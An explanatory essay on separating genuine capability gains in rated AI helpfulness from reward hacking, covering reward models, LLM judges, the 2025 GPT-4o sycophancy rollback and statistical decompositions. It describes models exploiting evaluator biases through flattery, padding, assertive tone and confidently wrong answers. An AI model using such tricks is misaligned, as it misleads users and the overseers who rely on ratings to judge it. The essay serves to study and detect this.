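# How to tell whether a gain in rated AI helpfulness is real capability or exploitation of the raters' weaknesses

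## Ratings, reward models and what they leave out

A helpfulness rating is a judgement of how well an AI system's answer serves the person who asked for it. The *evaluator* who makes this judgement may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or another AI model. Developers use ratings both to train a new system and to compare it with an old one. When the new system earns higher ratings than its predecessor (a *rated gain*), its answers may be better. Because it was trained on ratings, it may also have learned to produce whatever its evaluators reward by mistake, such as length or a confident tone. Both can contribute to the same gain. Telling them apart starts with understanding how ratings are produced and what information is lost when a reader's opinion is reduced to a number.

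### How people rate answers

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant how to remove duplicates from a Python list without changing the order of the items. One answer gives the correct code, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, and a sentence of explanation. A second answer praises the question, runs to three headed sections with a worked example, and recommends `list(set(items))`, assuring the programmer that the order will be preserved. The second answer is wrong because a Python set does not keep track of order. The mistake is easy to miss because the code returns 1, 2, 3 when tested on the numbers 1, 2, 2, 3. It takes a less tidy list, such as a list of words, to reveal it.

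Raters can score each answer from 1 to 5, give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or compare two answers and pick the better one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes comparison as the common choice for training. Some comparison forms offer five options, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Others offer eight, which leaves no middle option for a tie. Developers often reduce the rater's choice to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

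The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where users put any question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024) chose comparisons because thousands of strangers are unlikely to apply the same grading standard, but each can say which of two answers they prefer. Unsure voters can press "tie" or "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

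A system's *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins, is a relative measure. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

### From votes to a trained model

To rank many systems from pairwise votes, statisticians use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every system one number, its score, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

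P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, and equal scores give 50%. If A wins 75% of its comparisons with B (odds of 3 to 1) and B wins 60% of its comparisons with C (odds of 1.5 to 1), the score gaps are the natural logarithms of those odds, about 1.10 and 0.41. They add up to about 1.50, so the model predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. Real votes never fit perfectly, so Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The reasons for a vote do not enter the calculation, so a vote for working code counts the same as a vote for attractive headings.

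Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the same kind of vote into training. Developers first collect comparisons between pairs of answers. They then fit a *reward model*, typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for any question and answer. The Bradley-Terry formula serves again, with answers in place of systems: fitting adjusts the reward model until the gap between its scores for two answers predicts which one raters chose. In the last step they train the *policy*, which is the assistant itself, seen as a distribution over the answers it might give to each prompt. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal of this step as

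maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where x is a prompt, y the policy's answer and r the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones it was fitted to. A cheaper method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

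Companies now combine several rewards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it considers correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, when setting reward signals. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final result, but for open-ended questions, a model trained or prompted to evaluate answers still has to provide the score.

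### Judges and rubrics

That evaluator is increasingly an *LLM judge*, a language model that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for grading them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. This is limited evidence that a judge is reliable, since it can also agree with people when they are wrong. Yet human votes remain an important reference for validating judges, including in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judge models that run locally.

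The instructions often take the form of a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give each criterion a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. They calculate the score by adding the absolute weights of the desirable criteria met and the faults avoided, then dividing by the total absolute weight of all the criteria.

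For the Python question, a rubric might give 5 points for code that removes duplicates and keeps the order, 3 for a worked example, and 2 for making no false statement about Python. Short earns the 5 and the 2, so it scores 7 out of 10. A careful judge gives Long only the 3 for its example, but a judge that accepts Long's claim about the order gives it all 10. The rubric makes the grading easier to inspect, but a judge still has to decide whether each criterion is met. Padding also doesn't lower the score, because the rubric has no criterion for brevity.

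### Three quantities that can disagree

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things that are easy to confuse when reading a leaderboard. *Target quality* is what developers want, such as a correct program, and establishing it may take experts with no time limit. *Human ratings* are what people report in practice, usually in a hurry. The *training score* is the number that the policy learns to raise, whether it comes from a reward model, an LLM judge or an automatic check. This distinction does not depend on the paper's experiments, which are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in the training set-up and could not reproduce the result in the one setting they re-ran.

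With invented figures, the two Python answers might come out like this:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Target quality: does the code do what the user asked? | yes | no |
| Human ratings: share of raters who prefer it | 45% | 55% |
| Training score from a reward model | 0.5 | 2.0 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1.5 predicts that 82% of raters will prefer Long. The raters are in fact nearly split, with 55% preferring it. The reward model was trained on thousands of other comparisons in which the winning answer tended to have headings and worked examples, and it overstates their appeal here. More votes on pairs like this one would bring its prediction closer to 55%. But the raters also misjudged the code, because they tried one easy list and moved on, and more votes would not change the 55%.

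### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Reward hacking* occurs when training exploits such errors, so that the policy shifts towards answers that score well while the quality the score should track stays flat or falls. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition, under which optimising the score must make true performance worse. That definition is too narrow for judging a new assistant, which may give better answers than its predecessor and still get part of its rating from flattery. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control.

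Lambert distinguishes exploiting a reward model from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that exploits its reward model also scores highly on new questions, so testing it on fresh prompts with the same evaluator will not reveal the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the raters. They used its preferences to fit smaller reward models and then optimised policies against those. The small models' scores went on climbing, while the gold score climbed at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed the curve

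R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the price of moving in the RLHF formula). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

Random error in the training score explains part of such a gap. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in true quality. Gao and colleagues derive this result and note that under these assumptions quality would still rise whenever the score did. The fall they observed needs a further cause, such as errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on.

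More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical model that the largest achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL divergence from the starting model allowed in training. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, closely matched the predicted dependence on M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation risks raising the training score without increasing the true gain.

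Both studies use a model in place of human raters. Their results therefore describe the gap between training score and ratings, but do not show how far human ratings differ from target quality.

### Reading a rise in the scores

A rise in the training score is uninformative by itself, because training is designed to raise that score. Mahmoud and colleagues ran rubric-based training twice on medical questions and twice on science questions, with a weak LLM judge supplying the reward in one run on each subject and a strong one in the other. In all four runs the training score was highest at or very near the end, so all four looked successful from the training curves alone. A separate panel of three stronger judges, which played no part in training, also scored the results. The panel's score rose along with the training score when the training judge was strong, but peaked midway when it was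 weak.

A rise in human ratings is better evidence of a real gain than a rise in reward model score. Ordinary RLHF trains the policy against the reward model, so a trick has to work on both the reward model and people before it can raise human ratings. Many tricks don't work on people. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because of some numerical quirk in the reward model, and a person would reject such an answer at a glance. But the reward model is itself trained on human votes. If raters tend to trust a confident tone, the reward model will probably reward it, the policy will adopt it, and the next group of raters will approve.

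In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch, a small number of users tried the update, and their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Within days it began to withdraw the update because the model had become markedly *sycophantic*, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses at the expense of sound judgement. Because thumbs clicks were both a training reward and part of the pre-launch evidence, the test was less independent than it looked. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the shift, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs reward contributed. But it shows that users can prefer a model that its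 own developer later judges to be worse.

Suppose a developer's new model wins 62% of 1,000 comparisons against its predecessor, excluding ties, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.49. Chance could move the win rate by about three percentage points either way, so raters do prefer the new model, and more votes would only make that more certain. Two equally attractive models would split the votes evenly, which leaves 12 points to explain. The new model may make fewer mistakes of the kind in Long's code, or it may make just as many and present its answers better. It may even make more mistakes and win because its presentation outweighs the errors that raters notice. The win rate is compatible with all three explanations, so the developer needs to know how many of the 12 points would remain if the raters had judged every answer correctly.

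## Defining the two parts of a gain and computing them

One natural way to define the *competence part* of a gain, the share that comes from better answers, is as the points that would remain if raters judged every answer correctly. The *exploitation part* would then be the rest, the share that comes from raters' errors and biases, whether or not anyone intended it. Some researchers instead measure how much of the gain comes through the content of the answers and how much through their *surface features*, such as length, lists and tone. Others change the features that should not matter and measure how much of the gain remains. These definitions can give different figures for the same two systems.

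### Comparing the rating with the truth

The simplest definition of exploitation is the part of the rated gain that has no matching gain in target quality. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) defines "proxy gaming" this way. Mahmoud and colleagues apply the idea to single rubric criteria. Every 25 training steps, they list the criteria that the training judge newly credits. Their "exploitation rate" is the weighted share of those new credits that all three reference judges reject. They treat the three judges as a stronger reference and "not ground truth", so the measure would miss an error that all four judges share.

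Subtracting the true gain from the rated gain does not reliably measure exploitation, because even an evaluator with steady habits misreports real gains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a system improves from 50% right to 60% right, this judge's approval rises only from 60% to 66%. Subtraction would put exploitation at minus 4 points, which makes no sense, since the ratings simply reflect only part of a real improvement. It is more useful to ask what each change contributed to the rating.

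### Splitting a change in approval

For tasks with right and wrong answers, this takes three numbers. Let c be the share of a system's answers that are correct. Let T be the *true approval rate*, the share of right answers that the evaluator approves, and F the *false approval rate*, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. Overall approval is then

A = cT + (1 − c)F.

The formula is an identity that follows from counting. It comes from medical screening, where T is a test's sensitivity and 1 − F is its specificity. Lee and colleagues use it for LLM judges.

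To split a change in A, note that when a product xy changes, the change equals (change in x) × (average y) + (average x) × (change in y), where each average is the mean of the before and after values. Applying this to cT and to (1 − c)F and collecting terms gives

ΔA = Δc × (T̄ − F̄) + c̄ × ΔT + (1 − c̄) × ΔF,

where Δ marks a change from the old system to the new one and a bar marks a before-and-after average. Nothing is left over. Here is an invented example:

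| | Old system | New system | Change | Weight | Points of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (c) | 50% | 52% | +2 | 0.725 − 0.50 = 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Right answers approved (T) | 70% | 75% | +5 | 0.51 | 2.55 |
| Wrong answers approved (F) | 40% | 60% | +20 | 0.49 | 9.80 |
| Overall approval (A) | 55% | 67.8% | +12.8 | | 12.80 |

Approval rises by 12.8 points, and more than three quarters of the rise comes from evaluators approving more wrong answers. Another 2.55 points come from evaluators recognising right answers more often, and 0.45 points come from more answers being correct.

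A perfect evaluator would have reported a gain of 2 points. These evaluators distinguish right answers from wrong ones so poorly that correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by only 22.5 percentage points on average. The system's 2-point improvement therefore explains 0.45 points of the rating gain. Reporting only one of these two figures can confuse readers.

The averages in the formula are a convention, and other weights give a different split. The correctness term is 2 × (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.6 points with the old system's approval rates as the weight, and 2 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.3 points with the new system's. Social scientists know this problem from the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) describes as a way to explain a difference in averages between two populations.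 The decomposition attributes one part of the difference to the populations' characteristics and the other to how outcomes depend on those characteristics. In the approval identity, correctness is the characteristic and approval is the outcome.

The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the reference group, differences in condition at admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference, they subtracted 0.7, though that figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Likewise, if F in the ratings table had risen to 80%, above T, the correctness term would be +0.6 with the old rates and −0.1 with the new ones. Averaging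 the two results would hide the disagreement, so Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both.

The evaluator's error rates also have to come from each system's own answers. Anyone who knows T and F can recover correctness from approval by turning the identity around:

c = (A − F) / (T − F).

With the new system's rates, 67.8% approval gives the right answer, 52%, but with the old system's rates it gives 93%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of this kind of mistake with real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one LLM judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's T − F was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

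### Why a rise in false approval may be innocent

F can rise because a system has stopped making obvious mistakes, so the F term does not measure exploitation alone. Suppose the old system answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, 25 obviously wrong and 25 subtly wrong. Evaluators approve 70% of the right answers, 20% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones, so F, the approval rate for wrong answers, is 40% and overall approval is 55%. The new system fixes all 25 obvious errors and changes nothing else. F rises to 60% because only subtle errors remain, and overall approval rises to 67.5%.

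The entire 12.5-point gain comes from the repairs, which raised the chance of approval for 25 answers from 20% to 70%. Yet the identity assigns only 5 points to the correctness term and 7.5 to the F term, even though no wrong answer has become more persuasive.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check each other's solutions without an answer key. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it approved 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. In their wrong solutions, weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which is harder to spot. The checkers' approval rate for correct solutions rose only slightly with the strength of the model they were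 checking. The study did not train any models against these checkers.

One remedy is to compare the systems on the same questions, as Wen and colleagues do by calculating the false approval rate only on questions that both the old and the new model get wrong. In the invented case, those are the 25 subtle errors, and F stays at 60%. If F still rises on such questions, the new system's wrong answers really have become harder to reject, though this can happen without anyone training the system to deceive. The restricted rate helps to interpret the F term, but it can't be put straight back into the identity because it leaves out questions that only one system gets wrong.

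### Swapping surface features between systems

Many requests have no answer key. For these, researchers can rewrite the old system's answers to match the new system's length, layout and tone without changing their content. If ratings rise, the increase is the part of the gain that comes from presentation.

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, or *mediator*. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised it in 1992. A typical question was what fraction of quitting smoking's effect on heart attacks does not pass through blood pressure. They called the answer a "pure direct effect", which the computer scientist Judea Pearl later renamed a "natural direct effect".

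Here the "treatment" is the choice of system, with 0 for the old one and 1 for the new one, and the mediator is the set of surface features. Let M(0) and M(1) be the features that each system gives its answer to a particular prompt. Let Y(s, m) be the rating that system s's content would receive if it appeared with features m, and let E stand for the average over prompts. The rated gain is E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. Its two routes are

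natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))],

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The direct effect is the gain from new content in the old presentation. The indirect effect is the gain from old content in the new presentation, and on this definition it is the exploitation part. The two add up to the rated gain only if the effect of presentation is the same for both systems' content. Suppose evaluators approve answers at these invented rates:

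| | Old surface features | New surface features |
|---|---|---|
| Old content | 50% | 53% |
| New content | 56% | 65% |

The total gain is 15 points. Changing the presentation first adds 3 points, and changing the content then adds 12. Changing the content first adds 6, and changing the presentation then adds 9. So content accounts for either 6 or 12 points, depending on the order. The order matters because the two changes *interact*. For example, the new layout might show each step of a derivation, which helps much more when the derivation is good.

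Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, give both orders and note that they generally differ when there is an interaction. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents a three-part decomposition of group differences that lists the interaction separately. Decomposed this way, the gain in the table is 6 points from content alone, 3 from presentation alone and 6 from their interaction. Splitting the interaction equally would give content 9 points and presentation 6, but that split is only an accounting convention and doesn't settle whether a layout that makes good work easier to follow is a merit or a trick.

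The *controlled direct effect* instead measures how the systems would compare if all answers had one fixed length or layout. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains how this differs from the natural direct effect using a drug that works only in combination with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If the patient's aspirin intake stays at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If the patient has to take aspirin either way, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, better reasoning may not raise ratings when answers are two lines long but may raise them a lot when answers fill a page. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates an effect of this kind for an LLM judge by estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers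 were as long as the baseline's.

### What the swap assumes

If researchers have only the original answers and their ratings, they never see new content in the old presentation. They have to infer its rating, and Nabi and Benkeser list four conditions that make this possible:

- *Consistency*: the rating under hypothetical features m equals the actual rating whenever the answer really has those features.
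- *Positivity*: for every kind of prompt, each system sometimes produces each feature. If the new system never writes fewer than 400 words, its record contains no evidence about how people would rate its short answers.
- *No hidden common causes*: nothing unmeasured influences both the features and the rating. Hard questions, for example, may attract longer answers and lower scores.
- *Cross-world independence*: among prompts that are alike in all measured respects, the rating that one system's content would get with given features is unrelated to the features that the other system would have used.

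The last condition is the most controversial, because it links two situations that cannot both occur for the same patient. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) points out that even an experiment cannot verify it and that, without it, the data determine the natural effects only if researchers add other assumptions. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which the condition fails even though the treatment does not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. With AI systems, the condition might fail if the old system writes at length on questions that need detail and raters also reward length more on those questions. A researcher who has not measured the need for detail would then split the gain incorrectly.

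AI researchers have an advantage over medical ones. Pearl notes that nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating that patient. But AI researchers can send the same prompt to both systems and observe both M(0) and M(1). A person or another model can then rewrite the new answer in the old presentation, and evaluators can rate the result. The researchers no longer need to assume cross-world independence, but they do need to know that the rewrite changed only the presentation.

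Nabi and Benkeser also describe two ways to avoid the cross-world assumption by changing the question. *Interventional effects* replace the features the other system would have used on this prompt with a random draw from the features it uses across all prompts. This needs only the first three conditions, but the draw might give a mathematical proof the length of a greeting. *Separable effects* are defined by splitting the treatment into two components that someone could switch on independently, one acting only through the mediator and the other only outside it. A developer who retrains a system with only one part of the reward changed comes close to this in practice, if that part affects only presentation.

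### What survives a change of presentation

The invariance definition starts from a list of things that should make no difference. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) states the requirement for any model f that makes a prediction from an input X. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z. If f is an evaluator and Z is the use of headings, then an answer should get the same score with headings as without them.

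Real evaluators fail this test, so we need to measure how much of the gain depends on the failure. Suppose a new system leads by 12 points, but by only 7 when evaluators see both systems' answers in the same plain format. Then 7 points of the gain are competence and 5 are exploitation. The 7 points approximate a controlled direct effect, where format is the mediator and is held fixed at plain.

Akter and colleagues put the idea into a single number. They measure how far an answer's score falls when they change its format and keep its content (Δfmt), and how far it falls when they change its content and keep its format (Δcnt). They then calculate

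G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and treat a high G as a sign of gaming. They describe G as lying between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when the two changes have opposite signs. In one of their own examples, Δfmt is 0.31 and Δcnt is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. Used as a warning light, that is harmless, but G cannot serve as the exploitation share of a gain. It also describes how sensitive the evaluator is to one answer. If the old and new systems both use headings, the evaluator's fondness for headings contributes nothing to the difference between them.

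The swap and the invariance test both miss false claims in an answer's content, which a comparison with correct answers would catch. The long Python answer, for example, contained a false assurance that the code would keep the order. That assurance would survive any faithful change of layout, so the approval it wins would count as competence. Both methods can therefore understate exploitation, even when researchers carry them out perfectly.

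### Length, clarity, confidence and warmth

They can also overstate it, because surface features such as length sometimes make a reply more useful. A reply about a medicine may be 60 words longer because it warns of a dangerous interaction with another drug. If researchers cut the reply to its old length, the warning may be lost, and part of a real improvement would then be counted as length bias. Akter and colleagues allow for this by counting verbosity as gaming only when the extra length adds no information. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable" mediator. That suits a leaderboard where developers can raise their scores by asking their models for more detail, but it is too strict as a general definition of quality.

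Clarity is harder to classify. In the worked example, 2.55 points came from evaluators approving more of the right answers. If they did so because the new system sets out its reasoning in a way readers can check, the gain is real, because a correct answer is of little use to a user who wrongly rejects it. But the same clarity should also expose mistakes, so F should fall. In the example, F rose by 20 points while T rose by 5, so T − F, the evaluators' ability to tell right from wrong, halved from 0.30 to 0.15. That looks more like a style that makes evaluators more willing to approve anything than like clarity. If so, the 2.55 points also count as exploitation, although they involve only correct answers.

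The same comparison applies to confidence. A system is *calibrated* if its expressed confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. An evaluator who relies on a calibrated system's tone will approve more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Removing all expressions of confidence would deprive the evaluator of useful information, and an invariance test would wrongly count any resulting loss of approval as exploitation. If a system sounds certain about everything, its tone doesn't indicate which answers are right, and any approval the tone wins is exploitation.

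Warmth has no such test, because it may have nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may want a reply that is kind as well as accurate, and kindness is then part of what makes it helpful. Praise for a bad business plan may feel just as pleasant but lead the user to lose money. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to decide what the system is supposed to do for people.

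### Do preferences define helpfulness or measure it?

On one view, preferences define helpfulness. Users know what they wanted from a letter, a joke or a conversation, and an expert often has no further fact to check. A developer who discounts users' taste for lists or friendliness is substituting the developer's own taste. On this view, a human vote cannot be mistaken, and exploitation is possible only where a reward model or LLM judge departs from human preferences. Much of the technical work is based on this assumption. Lee and colleagues correct an LLM judge against human judgement, which they treat as the truth, and Akter and colleagues treat human preference as the true objective for language models. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for the LLM judge's length bias because they had found similar biases in people. Dubois and colleagues added the correction after developers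 had exploited the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on humans.

The alternative view is that preferences are only a measure of helpfulness, and sometimes a bad one. The programmer who prefers the long Python answer wants code that keeps the order, and would change their vote if they discovered that the answer's code does not. Wen and colleagues therefore use correctness as their standard. Dubois and colleagues accept Chatbot Arena's human votes only as a "silver standard", because internet users may focus more on surface features than on facts.

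Even if preferences define helpfulness, someone has to decide whose preferences count. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess, and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. Some of this disagreement is surely noise, because each user asked an average of 59 different questions and the dataset covered 20 models. But people also differ in how much detail or formality they want, so a change that raises the average rating can make a system worse for many of them.

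A middle position is to use the preferences users would have if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. This works well for the Python answer, which an informed programmer would reject, and it still counts warmth that people want on reflection. It works less well for flattery, which some people enjoy even when they recognise it. There, a developer may have to look at what happens to users later as well as what they say they prefer.

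The choice of target can matter more than refining the arithmetic. In the worked example, all 12.8 points are competence if the approvals came from users and their approval defines helpfulness. If helpfulness means giving correct answers, the system improved by 2 points, and most of the rated gain came from wrong answers that users failed to reject. A developer should therefore choose the target before seeing the results, because afterwards they could argue that users wanted almost any surface feature that won votes.

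## Finding the evaluator's weaknesses

Once a developer has defined the target, the next step is to list the features that evaluators wrongly reward. Methods that adjust ratings or rewrite answers can correct only for the features on that list. If evaluators reward invented citations and citations are not on the list, the votes gained from them will be counted as real capability.

Published lists of biases are a sensible place to start. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names 12 biases of LLM judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also covers 12, including length, appeals to authority, assertive tone, sycophancy and the order of the answers. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges adds a tendency to score related models higher.

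Each item then needs a test on the evaluator in use. One option is the invariance test, in which two answers differ only in the feature. A harsher test gives the feature to a wrong answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds made-up citations, phrases such as "It is definitively established that", or equations and step headers to wrong answers, and pairs them with correct answers in plain or hesitant prose. Failing this test shows that a judge lets presentation outweigh correctness. Even a judge that passes may let presentation decide between answers of similar quality, which are what a developer usually has when comparing two successive versions of an assistant.

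### The same pairs for people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared how people, reward models and LLM judges chose between paired answers with matched content. They studied length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had a language model write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, with one version exaggerating the feature. They collected three human votes on every pair and used the majority as the reference. Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the same versions.

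Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The pairs were difficult by design, since their content hardly differed, so models probably agree with people more often on ordinary answers. But these pairs show how an evaluator chooses when the answers differ almost entirely in presentation.

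A model can often pick the exaggerated version without often disagreeing with people. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but reward models disagreed with people least about lists, about 15% of the time, because people liked them too. Whether this shared preference is a weakness depends on what the developer is aiming for.

The reverse problem occurs with sycophancy. Reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on a substantial share of the pairs. If two evaluators each chose flattery half the time and their choices were unrelated, they would disagree on half the pairs, and comparing their overall rates would not reveal it.

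LLM judges also preferred the sycophantic answer more often overall, about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With 100 pairs, chance can move one evaluator's percentage by roughly 10 points either way, so this gap is far too large to be luck. The models' 60.1% preference for longer answers is much less certain.

The human figure for sycophancy comes from people who were watching somebody else being flattered. The researchers had generated the questions for the study, which expressed opinions such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical work. Users may react differently when their own opinions are praised, as OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up clicks on its GPT-4o update suggests.

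### People

Experimental evidence supports the idea that a confident tone hides mistakes from human raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, then marked the answers for errors. Because the instructions could change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error and used their own labels as an "expert" standard.

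Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the experts did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the experts found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). That correlation alone is weak evidence of a bias, because good answers may sound more certain. The comparison with expert labels is stronger evidence, though the experts were the researchers, who knew what they were looking for. Because the models are long out of date, the direction of the effect is more useful today than its size.

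Asking people about errors one by one does not fully solve the problem. In another part of the study, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer to a different question. They rightly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgement of its accuracy, which did not depend on the question. When one group of workers gave overall scores and another marked errors, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did.

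In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, people chose the longer of two answers in 60.2% of comparisons. Some of those longer answers were surely better, so the figure is more an upper limit on the bias than an estimate of it. The same caveat applies to lists. In 2,500 comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues took from a reward model's training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

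### Reward models

A reward model fitted to such votes can make a mild human tendency much stronger. On the rewritten pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked the exaggeration. As with the long Python answer, the reward model had probably learned to overrate features that often accompany winning answers.

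Developers have tried to remove these problems from newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that length, overconfidence and sycophancy still caused errors.

In some newer reward models, the length bias has reversed. The researchers tested reward models on grade-school mathematics problems by comparing an incorrect answer with a correct one, and then with a padded version of the same correct answer. The two original answers averaged 184 and 171 words, and the padded version 477. An older model did no better than chance on the original pair but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models did worse with the padded version, because their developers had trained them on data selected to discourage verbosity. A developer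 who assumes that evaluators always favor long answers could therefore correct these models' scores in the wrong direction.

To test five reward models for a bias toward overconfidence, Fein and colleagues added openings such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. Adding one to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one that sounded certain. Training an AI with any of these reward models would tend to discourage it from expressing honest doubt.

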